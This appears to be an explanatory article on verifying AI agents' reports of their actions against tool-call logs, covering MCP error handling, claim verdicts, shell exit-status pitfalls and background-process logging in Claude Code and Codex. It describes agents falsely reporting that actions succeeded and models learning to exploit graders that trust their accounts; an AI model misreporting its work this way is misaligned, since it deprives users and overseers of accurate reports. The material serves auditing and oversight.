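# Checking AI agents' claims about executed actions against tool-call logs

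## What agents claim, what tool-call logs record and how the two are matched

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to do things such as run shell commands, query databases or send emails. The model itself only produces text. To use a tool, it writes a structured request, or *tool call*, that names the tool and gives its arguments. A surrounding program, the *harness*, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. When the task ends, the model writes a report for the user, who often reads only that report.

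Nothing in this arrangement ensures that the agent's report matches what happened. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) describes agents that state in the first person that an action succeeded when the tool call returned an error, timed out, failed a format check or never ran. The harness usually keeps a *tool-call log* with an entry for each call, so anyone who has the log can check the report against it. This check also matters during training. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) points out that a grader that takes an agent's account at face value may reward convincing false reports, and that a model trained on such rewards can learn to exploit the grader.

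A reviewer can answer many questions, but not all, by inspecting the finished work without a log. Sanayei and colleagues sorted 2,586 grading criteria from 100 personal-assistant runs by the evidence they need. Of these, 411 concerned the agent's conduct, such as which sources it consulted, in what order, and whether the figures it quoted match what its tools returned. Many such actions leave no trace in the final state.

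### The path of one tool call

The sequence here follows *Tools* (2026), the tool-calling part of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. The model picks a tool. The client, the part of the harness that handles the protocol, sends the tool's server a request with an identifier, the tool's name and the arguments (for example, 2, `get_weather` and New York). The server runs the tool and returns a response with the same identifier, the content (72°F, partly cloudy) and an error flag. The client passes the response to the model, which either calls another tool or writes its report.

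The model writes the tool name and the arguments, the tool's server writes the result, and the harness saves both in the log with details such as the time. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent software OpenClaw, describes session files that store each call with the tool's name, a unique identifier and the arguments. A later record repeats the identifier and holds the output, an error flag and a timestamp. For shell commands, this record also has optional fields for the duration and the *exit status*, the number a command returns when it ends (zero conventionally means success). Software outside the harness can build a similar record. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes a recorder that attaches to the hooks major agent frameworks offer for observing tool calls. It stores each call's name, arguments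 and reported result, and gets any approval decision from the harness.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works on recording what agents do, splits the usual log record into two objects. The call is an occurrence at a particular time, and the output is an artifact whose content may be false even though the call certainly took place. Wang and colleagues also grade records by origin. The harness emits some directly, people or models infer others after the run, and the agent itself declares the rest, which they rank as the weakest kind. On this scheme, an agent's report is a declaration, the log entry is a direct record, and the judgement that the entry supports the report is an inference, which can be wrong even when the log is accurate.

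The log itself has two weaknesses. The MCP specification recommends that clients log tool use for audit purposes but does not require it. Wang and colleagues also found that the systems they reviewed rarely report any protection of the record against later changes, so a log is about as trustworthy as whoever keeps it. Their corpus is curated rather than exhaustive, and the area is changing quickly.

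### Four strengths of claim and three verdicts

"I emailed the summary to Alice" can mean any of four things, each stronger than the last. *Issued* means that the model requested the call, *executed* that the tool started work, and *completed* that the work ended, whether or not it succeeded. *Took effect* means that the world changed as intended and the message went to Alice. Ordinary English gives little indication of which is meant. "I ran the tests" probably means that the run completed, whatever the result, whereas most readers will correctly take "I installed the package" as a claim that the package is now installed. Logs provide less evidence for the stronger claims. The harness receives the request directly, but its information about the effect usually comes only from the tool, unless someone performs a *state check*, a separate inspection of the system afterwards.

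Checking a claim against the log gives one of three verdicts: *supported*, *contradicted* or *undetermined*. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses the same three, calling the third "undecidable", for claims that organisations make about their agents, such as "a person approves every external email". The verdicts also apply to claims that agents make about themselves. Zhao proves that a sound rule using only the records must return "undecidable" when two possible histories would leave identical records but the claim is true in one and false in the other. Either firm verdict would be wrong in one of the two histories.

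The lemma suggests a general definition. Let L be the log and H(L) the set of all histories of the run that could have produced L. A claim is supported if it is true in every history in H(L), contradicted if it is false in every one, and undetermined if it is true in some and false in others. The result depends on which histories count as possible. Zhao assumes that an independent record-keeper accurately records whatever passes through it. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because a tool could return "success" after doing nothing, and almost no claim about effects would be supported unless we presumed that tools' return values are accurate.

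Claims differ in whether they are easier to support or to contradict. Zhao's are universal (*every* external email had approval), so one authenticated exception contradicts them, while support requires evidence that the record includes every email. A single matching entry supports a claim such as "I sent the email", but the absence of one contradicts it only if the record is complete. Agents' reports contain both types. "I changed no other files" is universal, like Zhao's claims, and a checker that treats it like "I sent the email" will accept it on far too little evidence.

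SAURON, built by Sanayei and colleagues, does not keep the third verdict. It marks each criterion as met or unmet, and anything still unresolved when its budget runs out becomes unmet, with a marker for missing evidence. That is a reasonable default for a grader, where an unproven success should get no credit. It is riskier in an audit, because without the marker it would be easy to mistake missing evidence for a violation. In one of Zhao's examples, a server has lost an hour of its log, and the approval for one email is missing from every surviving record. The approval may still have existed, so Zhao holds that reporting a violation would be an error.

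### How a logged call can end

Maxwell's software sits between the harness and the MCP servers and sorts calls into four outcomes, based on whether the tool ran and whether it succeeded.

- The call ends normally (ran, succeeded).
- The tool runs and reports its own failure (ran, did not succeed).
- The server rejects the call before execution, for example because an argument is missing (did not run).
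- The server crashes or closes the connection midway. Maxwell's software records such a call as run and unsuccessful.

A call that the tool reports as failed has still "completed" in the weak sense above, since it ended. A mail server might send the message and then crash before it responds, so the log entry neither supports nor contradicts the claim "I sent the email". Under MCP's current rules, a server can also respond that it needs further input, such as a user name, and the client then repeats the call under a new identifier. Two log entries may therefore belong to a single action, which only the second call carried out.

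The MCP error flag, `isError`, marks only some failures, because the protocol reports errors in two ways. A *protocol error* replaces the result and means there is a problem with the request, such as an unknown tool or a malformed message. A *tool execution error* arrives as an ordinary result with `isError` set to true. The specification lists the causes of such errors as outside service failures, invalid input and breaches of business rules.

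The March revision of the Model Context Protocol (2025) listed invalid arguments among the protocol errors. A later proposal, the Model Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, moved them under the `isError` flag so that the model could read the message, correct the arguments and try again. This helps agents finish their tasks, but `isError: true` now marks both calls that the server rejected before running the tool and calls that failed partway, which may already have changed something. A checker has to read the error text to tell them apart. Maxwell's software looks for standard error codes and phrases typical of validation failures, and if the text is unclear, it treats the tool as having run.

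Under the specification, clients should pass tool execution errors to the model but may choose whether to pass on protocol errors. The *Errors* page in the Model Context Protocol's TypeScript toolkit documentation describes a protocol error as one the model never sees. An agent may therefore falsely report success after a rejection that never entered its context.

### Matching claims to entries

A checker first has to *extract the claims* from the agent's report, one action at a time. Maxwell's program masks text that asserts nothing, such as negations, conditionals, quotations and code blocks. A small language model then scores whether each remaining clause asserts a finished action with an outside effect. Sentences like "attempted X, but failed" still caused false alarms, because the program separated the attempt from the admission of failure.

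Next the checker *finds candidate calls* and joins each one to its result through their shared identifier. Searching for a single tool name can miss relevant calls, since several tools can perform the same action. Maxwell groups tools into families of actions, but this fails when a harness has tools with unfamiliar names. `execute_sql` and `git_commit` fell outside the families and produced further false alarms.

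The checker then *compares the details*. The tool must be capable of the claimed action, and its arguments must name the claimed target. The checker compares whole names, so an entry about `old_report.txt` does not support a claim about `report.txt`. The number of entries must also match, so a claim about two emails needs two entries. To check order, SAURON takes exactly two events and compares their positions in the record. As Wang and colleagues stress, the fact that one event followed another does not establish that it depended on the other. If a log shows failing tests followed by a rollback, the claim "I rolled back because the tests failed" still needs other evidence of the cause, such as a replay of the run with the test result altered.

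Some claims also concern what a tool returned. Sanayei and colleagues describe an agent that updates a savings report and replies only that the work is done. The saved report lists $1,147 in Amazon spending, but the account data the agent retrieved during the run shows $1,832.48. A checker that only confirmed that a lookup and a save had occurred would have accepted the agent's claim.

Finally, the checker *reads the outcome* and *gives a verdict*. Maxwell's program discards every rejected or failed call before it looks for support. SAURON uses ordinary code for exact comparisons and a separate model call for looser ones. That call receives only the claim and the cited passage, so the investigator's earlier reasoning cannot influence it. Neither system counts the agent's own narration as evidence of what it did.

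### Five claims against four entries

Suppose a log holds four entries. A `create_ticket` call succeeded. A shell command to install a package exited with status 1. The server rejected a `send_email` call because an argument was missing. A shell command to restart a service exited with status 0. The agent reports that it created the ticket, installed the package, emailed the team, restarted the service and checked the error log.

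| Claim | Entry | Issued | Executed | Completed | Took effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Created the ticket | `create_ticket`, success | supported | supported | supported | supported |
| Installed the package | shell, exit status 1 | supported | supported | supported | contradicted |
| Emailed the team | `send_email`, rejected | supported | contradicted | contradicted | contradicted |
| Restarted the service | shell, exit status 0 | supported | supported | supported | undetermined |
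| Checked the error log | none | undetermined | undetermined | undetermined | undetermined |

The ticket claim is *supported* if the arguments describe the ticket in the report and the tool's result is accurate. A ticket number in the result would make a state check easy.

The installation claim is *contradicted*. The agent did run the installer, and the installer ended by signalling failure. The package might still be on the machine from some earlier installation, but that is a different claim from the one the agent made. (If the shell line joined several commands, the exit status may belong to another of them.)

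The email claim is also *contradicted*, and at a lower level, because the tool never started. Under the current MCP rules, this entry could carry the same error flag as a message that the mail system refused after a real attempt, so a checker has to use the error text to tell whether the tool ran. The entry rules out only that *this* call sent the email, so the claim could still be true only if the message went out by another route.

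The claim "I ran the restart command and it ended without error" is *supported*. The claim that the service is up again is *undetermined*, because the exit status shows only how the command ended. The ticket tool's result, by contrast, shows the effect of the call.

The remaining claim concerns the error log. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025), a framework for judging whether agents did what they set out to do, gives a checklist for such claims of verification: find the call that would support the claim, check whether it returned relevant data, and then check whether the data support the claim. The first step fails here because no entry in the tool-call log shows a file read, a log search or a shell command that prints a log. The agent could have meant error output from the failed installation, if there was any, though few readers would call that the error log. The claim is *undetermined*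 until the checker knows what the tool-call log covers. If it covers everything the agent could have used to read a log, the claim is *contradicted*.

### When a missing entry refutes a claim

A missing entry refutes a claim only if every channel through which the agent could have performed the action writes to the log, and only if the checker has searched the whole log. Searching the whole log mostly takes care. SAURON tests for the absence of a named tool across all recorded calls, and it does not count an exploratory search without matches or a truncated view of the record as proof of absence. Whether every channel writes to the log depends on how the agent's environment is built.

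Shell access is the most common gap in tool-call logs. An agent with a shell can send an email with a command-line mail program or a web request to a mail provider, and the log will have no `send_email` entry. If the harness records the full command, the recipient may be visible there, but when the command runs a script, the recipient may appear only in the script. Maxwell says his own software covers all tool traffic only where the agent has no direct shell or built-in web tool outside the servers the software watches. In the example above, the checker can at least read the two shell commands and see whether either one mentions mail or a log file.

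A search of the main session file can also miss the email even when the harness has logged every call. An agent can hand part of a task to a *subagent*, a second agent that works on its behalf, and the email may then appear only among the subagent's calls. Similarly, OpenClaw can run scheduled jobs in isolated sessions, which have their own files.

One remedy is to check for the action at a point it must pass through, whatever its origin. Zhao describes an invented case in which an agent's log is signed and chained so that later edits can be detected, and the log passes every test. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which all external email must cross, recorded four. Signatures protect existing entries but can't reveal that an entry was never written. A complete gateway log would refute a false "I emailed the client" whichever channel the agent might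 have used. Supporting a true claim is harder because, in Zhao's case, people may also use the agent's mail account. The gateway log shows that a fourth email left the firm, but determining who sent it requires another record, such as an identifier for the sending program.

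## What one logged shell command establishes

An agent with a shell can join several commands in one line, and the harness typically records a single exit status for all of them. Such a line is a *compound command*, though the shell standard uses the term more narrowly, for loops, conditionals and groups. If the agent then reports "I built the project", the logged status may belong to a command other than the build.

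Two documents define what the status means. The Open Group's *Shell Command Language* (2024) is the shell chapter of POSIX, the common standard for Unix-like systems. The manual for Bash, GNU's widely used shell, covers the same material and adds Bash's own features.

### How one status covers several commands

Bash returns the status of the last command it executed, according to GNU's *Exit Status*. That need not be the last command in the text, because some operators skip commands. GNU's *Lists of Commands* gives the rules. With `a; b`, the shell runs `b` whatever `a` returned. With `a && b` it runs `b` only if `a` returned zero, and with `a || b` only if `a` returned something else. In a *pipeline*, `a | b`, both commands run together and the output of `a` becomes the input of `b`. The pipeline normally returns the status of `b`. (A single `&` starts a command in the background and always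 yields 0.)

A checker has to apply these rules in reverse, from the logged status to the commands. The table applies when the shell uses default settings and runs the line to its end.

| Line | If the logged status is 0 | If it is not 0 |
|---|---|---|
| `a; b` | `b` succeeded; `a` ran with unknown result | `b` failed; `a` ran with unknown result |
| `a && b` | both succeeded | `a` failed and `b` never ran, or `b` failed |
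| `a \|\| b` | `a` succeeded and `b` never ran, or `a` failed and `b` succeeded | both failed |
| `a \| b` | `b` succeeded; `a` started, result unknown | `b` failed; `a` started, result unknown |
| `a \|\| true` | `a` ran with unknown result | cannot happen |
| `if a; then b; fi` | `a` failed and `b` never ran, or both succeeded | `a` succeeded and `b` failed |
| `for x in list; do a; done` | the last round succeeded, or the list was empty | the last round failed |

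An exit code of 0 is most informative when commands are joined only by `&&`, where it means that every command returned 0. Mixing in other operators removes that guarantee. For example, `make && echo PASS || echo FAIL` returns 0 whether the build passes or fails, because one of the two `echo` commands always runs last and succeeds. A checker has to read the printed word to tell which happened.

A loop's exit status can hide many failures. Suppose an agent runs `for f in $(git diff --name-only); do ./check.sh "$f"; done` to check each changed file. If ten files changed and only the tenth passes, the loop still returns 0. If no files changed, the loop body never runs and the status is also 0.

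The shell runs a group of commands in parentheses in a *subshell*, a copy of itself with its own working directory and variables. The group still returns the status of its last command, but changes to the directory or variables are lost when it ends. After `(cd build)` returns 0, the claim "I am now in the build directory" is therefore false. According to GNU's *Pipelines*, Bash also runs each stage of a pipeline in its own subshell by default, so `cd build | tee log.txt` does not change the main shell's directory.

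According to the same page, Bash waits for every stage of a foreground pipeline to end, so a logged exit status shows that all the stages ended. POSIX requires a shell to wait only for the last stage, so in another shell, an earlier stage could still be running when the harness writes its log entry.

A syntax error is another exception to the table. If a one-line command contains one, the shell runs none of it. In a command of several lines, the shell runs each complete command before it parses the next, so commands above the error may already have changed something. The final non-zero status does not contradict claims about those commands.

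### A build that always returns 0

In the line `cd build && make | tee log.txt; echo done`, `make` builds the software, and `tee` copies its input both to its own output and to `log.txt`. The pipe binds most tightly, then `&&`, then the semicolon. The shell therefore changes directory and, if that succeeds, runs `make` with its output going through `tee`. It then prints "done" whether or not the earlier commands succeeded.

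| What happens | `cd build` | `make` | `tee log.txt` | `echo done` | Logged status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| `cd` fails | not 0 | never ran | never ran | 0 | **0** |
| `make` fails | 0 | not 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The logged status is always that of `echo`, so the command text and status alone don't establish whether the build succeeded. They also don't establish whether the weaker claim "I ran the build" is true, because the shell never started `make` if `cd` failed. The entry does support the claims that the agent issued the line, that the shell tried to change directory and that `echo` ran.

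The output can establish more, because a failing `cd` prints an error message and a failing `make` usually does too. But "done" appears in all three cases, so a model or checker that reads it as a sign of completion will be wrong in two of them.

The file `log.txt` may also lack the error messages that explain a failed build. A plain pipe carries only a command's standard output, while error messages normally go to standard error, which bypasses `tee`. An agent that later reads the file could therefore accurately report that "the build log contains no errors" even though the build failed. Writing `|&` instead of `|` makes Bash send both standard output and standard error through the pipe.

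### What pipefail, set -e and && change

Shells have two standard settings for catching hidden failures, both off by default. With `pipefail` on, a pipeline returns the status of its rightmost failing stage, or 0 if no stage failed. The setting dates from a 1998 version of the Korn shell. In *Add set -o pipefail*, Weeks asked for it to be added to POSIX because, in his experience, most pipelines in scripts need every stage to succeed. The other setting, `set -e`, makes the shell exit as soon as a command fails, with several exceptions.

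Neither `pipefail` nor `set -e` alone changes the logged status in the two failures above. With `pipefail`, the pipeline fails when `make` fails, but the shell still runs the `echo` after the semicolon, and the log records that command's 0. With `set -e`, the pipeline still returns the 0 from `tee` when `make` fails, so the shell doesn't exit.

If `cd build` fails, the shell still carries on to `echo done`, despite `set -e`. This is one of the exceptions to `set -e`, given in both POSIX and GNU's *The Set Builtin*. The shell ignores the failure of any command in an `&&` or `||` list other than the last, and `cd build` comes before the `&&`. The exception exists because a command before `&&` serves as a test, and tests are expected to fail sometimes. It is unhelpful here because whoever wrote the line almost certainly wanted a missing directory to stop everything.

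Replacing the semicolon with `&&` gives `cd build && make | tee log.txt && echo done`. Now if `cd` fails, the shell skips the rest of the line and returns a nonzero exit status. If `make` fails, `echo done` still runs and the line returns zero, because the pipeline's exit status comes from `tee`, which succeeds.

We can compare the versions by counting the ways the line can run when `echo` succeeds. If `cd` fails, `make` and `tee` don't run, so there is one way. If `cd` succeeds, `make` and `tee` can each succeed or fail, so there are four more. The original line returns 0 in all five cases.

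| Version of the line | Status if `cd` fails | Status if `make` fails | Histories that end in 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| With `pipefail` | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| With `set -e` | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| With `set -e` and `pipefail` | 0 | not 0 | 2 |
| `&&` instead of `;` | not 0 | 0 | 2 |
| `&&` instead of `;`, with `pipefail` | not 0 | not 0 | 1 |

`set -e` alone rules out two histories because it catches a failing `tee`. In the last version only, a logged 0 means that every command succeeded, which supports the claim that `make` completed without an error. Another fix is to keep both settings and follow `cd build` with a semicolon, so that `set -e` applies to it.

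The exceptions to `set -e` also affect code that looks protected. Lincoln Loop's *Bash set -e, Compound Commands, and &&* describes a script that kept running after a command failed inside an `&&` list in a `for` loop. The loop returned a failure status, but the shell ignored it because it came from a failure the shell had already ignored inside the loop. This rule doesn't apply to subshells, so in `set -e; (cd build && make | tee log.txt); echo done`, a failing `cd` stops the line before `echo done`.

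The Open Group gives an example closer to what an agent might report, in which a function starts a server and then prints "some_server started successfully". The script sets `set -e` and calls the function as `start || echo some_server failed`. Because the call comes before `||`, the shell ignores `set -e` throughout the function. If the server fails to start, the function still prints the success message and returns 0, so both the output and the exit status in the log wrongly indicate success.

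Assignments produce a similar gap. `var=$(command)` returns the status of the command inside the brackets. *Why doesn't set -e do what I expected?*, a community FAQ, notes that `local var=$(command)` inside a function does not return that status, so the script continues even if the command fails. A checker that saw `set -e` at the top of a script and assumed that every line had succeeded would miss such failures.

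### Status and success for a single command

Even when an agent runs one command at a time, an exit status of 0 does not always show that the command did what the agent reports. `rm` normally prints an error and returns a nonzero status if a file is missing, but according to the manual page *rm(1p)*, with `-f` it neither prints a message nor changes its exit status. If an agent runs `rm -f cache.db`, gets 0 and reports "I deleted the cache", the log supports the claim that no file of that name remained when the command ended, but does not show whether a deletion took place. For most users the file's absence is what matters, but it may not be if the cache was in another folder.

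Without `-f`, `rm` can partially fail. If `rm old.log new.log` finds no `old.log`, it prints a message and goes on to the remaining files, as The Open Group's *rm* (2024) specifies. The exit status is non-zero even though `new.log` may have been deleted.

`grep`, which searches text for a pattern, returns 1 when it finds nothing and a higher value for real errors, such as an unreadable file. A status of 1 therefore supports the claim "no file uses the old function any more", but a harness that flags every non-zero status as an error will mark the successful search as failed. In a pipeline, the logged status can be the reverse of what a reader would expect. If an agent runs `make 2>&1 | grep error` and the build succeeds without printing a line that contains "error", the logged status is 1. If the build fails with an error message that `grep` finds, the logged status is 0.

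A command can also return 0 after the shell has erased its input. The shell sets up redirections before it starts the command, and `>` empties an existing file when it opens it, so in `sort names.txt > names.txt`, `sort` reads an empty file and succeeds. Unless the file was already empty or the shell's overwrite protection was on, the command alone is enough to show that the claim "I sorted the names" is false, whatever the exit status.

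Some statuses carry more information. GNU lists 127 for a command that the shell could not find, 126 for one that it found but could not execute, and 128 + *N* for one killed by signal *N*. After a single ordinary command, 127 usually contradicts even the claim that the command started. But a shell script returns the status of its last command, so 127 after `./deploy.sh` may mean that the script ran through to its last line and the shell could not find the program named there.

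### What the shell resolves only at run time

The log holds the text the agent wrote. Just before running each command, the shell replaces variables, wildcards and nested commands with values that depend on the state of the machine at that moment, so running the same text twice can result in different actions.

The effect of `rm -f $OLD_LOGS` depends on the variable's value. If it is empty, the shell runs `rm -f` with no file names, which also returns 0 without a message. Similarly, if `rm -f cache/*.tmp` matches no files, the shell passes the pattern to `rm` unchanged. `rm` then looks for a file literally called `*.tmp` and does not treat its absence as an error. The Open Group adds that the shell treats a folder it has no permission to list as one without matches. In that case, the agent could report that it had cleared the temporary files, and the command would have returned 0, even though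 all of them were still there.

The working directory matters most when the harness keeps one shell open across calls. Suppose an agent runs the build line from the example twice. The first time, `cd build` succeeds and the shell stays in `build`. The second time, `cd build` fails because there is no `build` folder inside `build`, so the shell skips `make`. The two log entries have the same text and the same status, but only the first call ran a build. If the agent then opens `log.txt`, it finds the first build's log and may well mistake it for the second's. A checker could see the problem if the harness recorded the working directory with each call.

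A log entry that reads `pytest` also does not show which program ran, though in practice it is nearly always the expected one. While reading the line, the shell may replace the name with an *alias*, a stored abbreviation. It then looks for a function of that name before it searches the folders in the `PATH` variable for a program.

Scripts leave a larger gap, because `./deploy.sh` may run hundreds of commands that the log doesn't show. Everything said about compound commands also applies inside the script. A checker can sometimes recover the script's contents from an earlier log entry in which the agent wrote the file, but only if nothing changed the file before the run. Reading the file after the run likewise works only if the file hasn't changed since.

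### What truncated output hides

A command's output often clarifies what its exit status doesn't, so it matters how much of the output is kept. A harness may shorten long output before passing it to the model, or store only part of it in the log. Keeping only the beginning loses a test summary at the end, while keeping only the end loses early errors. In `cd app; make; ./run_tests`, if `cd` fails, it prints a one-line error and the other two commands run in the wrong folder, perhaps on an older copy of the project. A log that keeps only the last hundred lines could then show all tests passing and omit the `cd` error.

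Truncated output can still contradict a claim. A surviving line that reads "3 tests failed" contradicts "all tests passed", however much is missing. But if the surviving output shows no warnings, the claim "the build gave no warnings" remains undetermined, because the missing part may contain one. It also matters where the output was cut. A false report may be an honest mistake if the model received only part of the output. If the model received all of it and only the log was truncated, a true report may be impossible to confirm.

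Agents can also shorten the output themselves, for example with `pytest | tail -5`. This removes the earlier lines from both the model's view and the log, and it replaces the exit status of the tests with that of `tail`. Using `head` can also change what the command does. `make | head -20` stops reading after twenty lines, and if the build then tries to print more, the system normally kills the writing process with signal 13. Bash would report that as 141, but without `pipefail` the line returns the 0 from `head`, so the entry looks like a success even though the agent may have interrupted its own build.

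### Getting a verdict for each command

The easiest remedy needs only the existing log. A checker can parse the line into a *syntax tree*, which shows how the commands nest, and use it to work out which commands the logged status applies to. For the build line, the tree has two branches under the semicolon. One is an `&&` list that contains `cd` and a pipeline of `make` and `tee`, and the other is `echo`. The logged 0 applies only to `echo`, so the checker marks `cd` as executed with unknown result, and `make` and `tee` as undetermined at every level above issued. If the line had used `&&` throughout with `pipefail` on, the 0 would have applied to all four commands.

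A real parser is necessary because a text search also matches text that is not a command. In `git commit -m "run make && make test"`, the quoted words are part of a commit message. Agents also write scripts by passing several lines of text to `cat`, so a log entry may contain `make test` as file content that no shell has run. POSIX has a formal grammar that distinguishes these cases, but Bash accepts constructs outside it, and parsing a command does not show what is in the scripts it calls. The parser also needs the settings in effect when the command ran, because in a shell that stays open, an agent may have switched on `pipefail` twenty calls earlier.

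Sending one command per call gives each command its own log entry, output and status. This adds evidence, whereas parsing only removes false verdicts. If `cd build` fails in its own call, the failure appears in both the log and the model's context. The method requires more calls, and a harness that starts a fresh shell each time must preserve the working directory some other way. It doesn't help with scripts, and it doesn't work for pipelines, because their stages have to run together.

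*Execution tracing*, turned on with `set -x`, makes the shell write each simple command to standard error after filling in variables and wildcards but before running the command. This resolves most of the run-time questions above. If `cd` fails in the build line, the trace shows `cd build` and `echo done` with no `make` between them, which contradicts "I ran the build". If `make` fails, the trace contains the same commands as a successful run, because the shell writes each command before running it. Tracing therefore supports claims that a command started, but it shows success or failure only indirectly, when a later command depended on the result.

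The trace goes to the same output stream as error messages, so truncation can remove it and a program can print lines that look like part of it. If a variable contains a password, the trace can copy it into the log. The trace ordinarily does not follow a script that runs as a separate program, and only the operating system's process records would show what that script started.

Bash keeps the exit status of every stage of a pipeline in a variable called `PIPESTATUS`. The Shell Scripting Tutorial's *Checking the exit status of ANY command in a pipeline* (2015) uses its first value to check a command piped into `tee`, because the ordinary exit status is that of `tee`. `PIPESTATUS` is also more informative than `pipefail`. In an example from the tutorial site Baeldung, a script fails with status 5, and the next two stages of the pipeline return 1 and 0. `pipefail` returns only the 1, which comes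 from a `grep` that found nothing, and omits the script's 5.

The main difficulty is when to read `PIPESTATUS`. The Bash 5.3 manual (GNU, 2024) defines it as covering the most recent foreground pipeline, and a single simple command counts as a pipeline. A harness that reads it at the end of the build line therefore gets only the 0 from `echo done`. The line has to save the values directly after `tee log.txt`. The saved values also show whether `cd` failed, because a failed `cd` leaves one non-zero value instead of the two left by the two-command pipeline.

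A pipeline stage can contain several commands, but `PIPESTATUS` keeps only one value per stage. Worley (2024), in *PIPESTATUS differs from $? for compound command*, examines a pipeline whose first stage is an `if` with a failing test. Both recorded values are 0, since an `if` that runs no branch returns 0. Worley counts three pipelines in that line, one nested inside another, so "the most recent pipeline" takes some care to interpret.

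Harness designers would probably get the most useful logs by allowing one command per call where possible and recording the exit status of each stage in any remaining pipelines. Tracing is worth adding when variables or wildcards determine what a command acts on. A checker working with existing logs has only the parser and the output.

### How far the specifications reach

These results all follow from written rules, so nobody has to observe an agent to establish them. One sequence of events that the rules allow, in which `make` never runs but the log still shows 0, is enough to prove that the logged 0 does not support "I ran the build". The proof holds for any model and any harness, provided that the shell follows the specification and the settings are known.

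The rules don't show how often agents join commands with semicolons, how often the hidden command fails, or how often an agent notices the error in the output and reports it. If nearly all builds succeed, nearly all claims that rest on such a line will be true, even though the log leaves each of them undetermined. A checker that treated every undetermined claim as false would then raise mostly false alarms, while one that accepted them all would miss the failures that the line hides. Which error does more harm depends on rates that we can get only from records of real runs.

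## Background processes, timeouts and retries

A harness usually waits for a command to end before it logs the exit status. With a server or a long test run, the call often returns early so that the agent can keep working. The log entry then describes a command that is still running, so any claim about the command's outcome needs evidence from later in the log.

### Starting a command with `&`

When a line ends in `&`, the shell makes a copy of itself to run the command and returns 0 without waiting for the copy. If an agent runs `./server &` and reports "I started the server", the 0 in the log shows only that the shell began trying to start it. Even the misspelt `./servr &` returns 0, because it is the copy that has to find the program.

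A trailing `&` also puts the whole `&&` list before it in the background. The command `cd app && npm install && npm start &` installs and then starts a JavaScript program, but both steps run in the background, so the exit code of 0 does not show that the installation worked.

Suppose a server spends two seconds loading its settings and then crashes because another program is already using its *port*, the numbered address where it listens for requests. By then the harness has logged exit code 0 for the launch command, and nothing updates the entry. An agent that reports "the server is running" ten seconds after the launch is wrong, but the entry looks the same as it would after a successful start. The error message may also be missing from the tool-call log, because agents often launch servers with `./server > server.log 2>&1 &`, which sends all the output to a file.

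A command to a *service manager*, a program that starts and supervises servers, can also return before the server is ready. Most Linux systems use systemd, whose start command is `systemctl start`. For services of the type "simple", systemd counts the service as started once it has created the process, before the program has loaded. For the type "notify", it waits until the program signals that it is ready. A successful exit status can therefore support either the claim that the process was created or the stronger claim that the program reported it was ready, depending on a configuration file that the log normally doesn't contain.

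### How Claude Code and Codex log background commands

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a setting on each shell call that runs the command in the background. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, the call immediately returns a task ID. The output goes to a file, which the model can read later with its file-reading tool. The log entry for the launch therefore contains no exit status that a checker could mistake for the command's own.

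Ordinary commands in Claude Code have a timeout of two minutes by default, and the model can request up to ten. When time runs out, the harness moves the command to the background instead of stopping it, unless the command starts with `sleep`. The result includes a notice that the command did not complete in time, along with the task ID and the output file. For a build command, this entry supports the claim "I started the build" and contradicts the claim "the build finished" at that point. If the user has turned off background tasks, the command stops at its timeout, so a checker can't tell from the timeout alone whether a build is still running.

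A command that moves to the background also loses any change of directory. If `cd build && make` takes longer than two minutes, the session stays in the old directory, and a later `./run_tests` may run a different script or none. Claude Code notes this in the result, so a checker doesn't have to infer the directory.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, emits one event when an item such as a command starts and another when it completes, according to OpenAI's *Codex App Server*. A sample start event in *app server*, a document in a fork of the Codex code, has the status "inProgress" and null values for the exit code, output and duration. The event stream in OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* spells the same status "in_progress". A checker has to treat a null exit code as unknown. In Python, the test `if not exit_code` is true both for 0 and for a missing value, so a checker that used this test to detect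 success would count every command that had just started as a success.

When a start event has no matching completion event, the main possibilities are that the command was still running when the record ended or that the record is incomplete. Either way, the record can't be used to confirm or refute a claim about whether the command finished.

Codex can also return from a command before the command finishes. According to *pi-unified-exec*, a reimplementation of Codex's shell tool, each call opens a session and returns after a set wait with the output so far and a session ID, which the model uses to request more output. A November 2025 change recorded in *Agent IDE*, the same fork of Codex, gives the default wait as ten seconds and lets the call return sooner if the process ends.

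With that wait, the log entry for the server that crashes after two seconds would show that it had ended, provided the agent started it without `&`. With `&`, the harness watches the shell, which ends at once. In either case, a crash after eleven seconds would come after the initial wait, and the agent would have to check again to detect it. OpenAI's *Configuration Reference* listed settings in April 2026 that allowed one such check to wait up to five minutes.

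### Jobs that stop and output that nobody reads

Claude Code stops its background tasks when it exits, so a server that started properly may be gone when the user looks for it. On macOS and Linux, this includes processes that have detached from the task's shell, a common way to keep a job alive. An agent's claim that the server "is running" can therefore be true when written and false a minute later. The only error in such a report is that it doesn't mention that the server will stop when Claude Code exits.

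Unattended runs also have time limits. If a user starts Claude Code for a single task with the prompt given as text, the run stays open after the report while a background command from the main conversation is running, by default for up to ten minutes from when the command entered the background. A user who reads the report later than that will probably find that a server it described as running has stopped. In other unattended sessions the default limit is thirty minutes, and the model can request up to two hours when it starts the command in the background.

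Subagents cause a less obvious version of the problem. In Claude Code, a command started by a subagent in the foreground stops when that subagent's run ends. The subagent may truthfully report "I started the server" to the main agent, which sees only this final result, not the calls behind it. If the main agent then tells the user that the server is running, the claim is false. A checker needs the subagent's log to find the launch and the harness's rules to know that the process has stopped.

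A background process can be stopped without a call by the model. A user can end a Claude Code task from a menu, and a program connected to Codex can stop all of a conversation's background terminals with one request. A checker that looks only for a `kill` command among the model's calls will miss both. The log may also omit the reason for a stop. Claude Code tells the model why when it ends a command at its background time limit, but when the operating system kills a command to enforce a memory limit, the result does not mention the limit. If the agent then blames a bug in the build, the log neither confirms nor rules out that cause.

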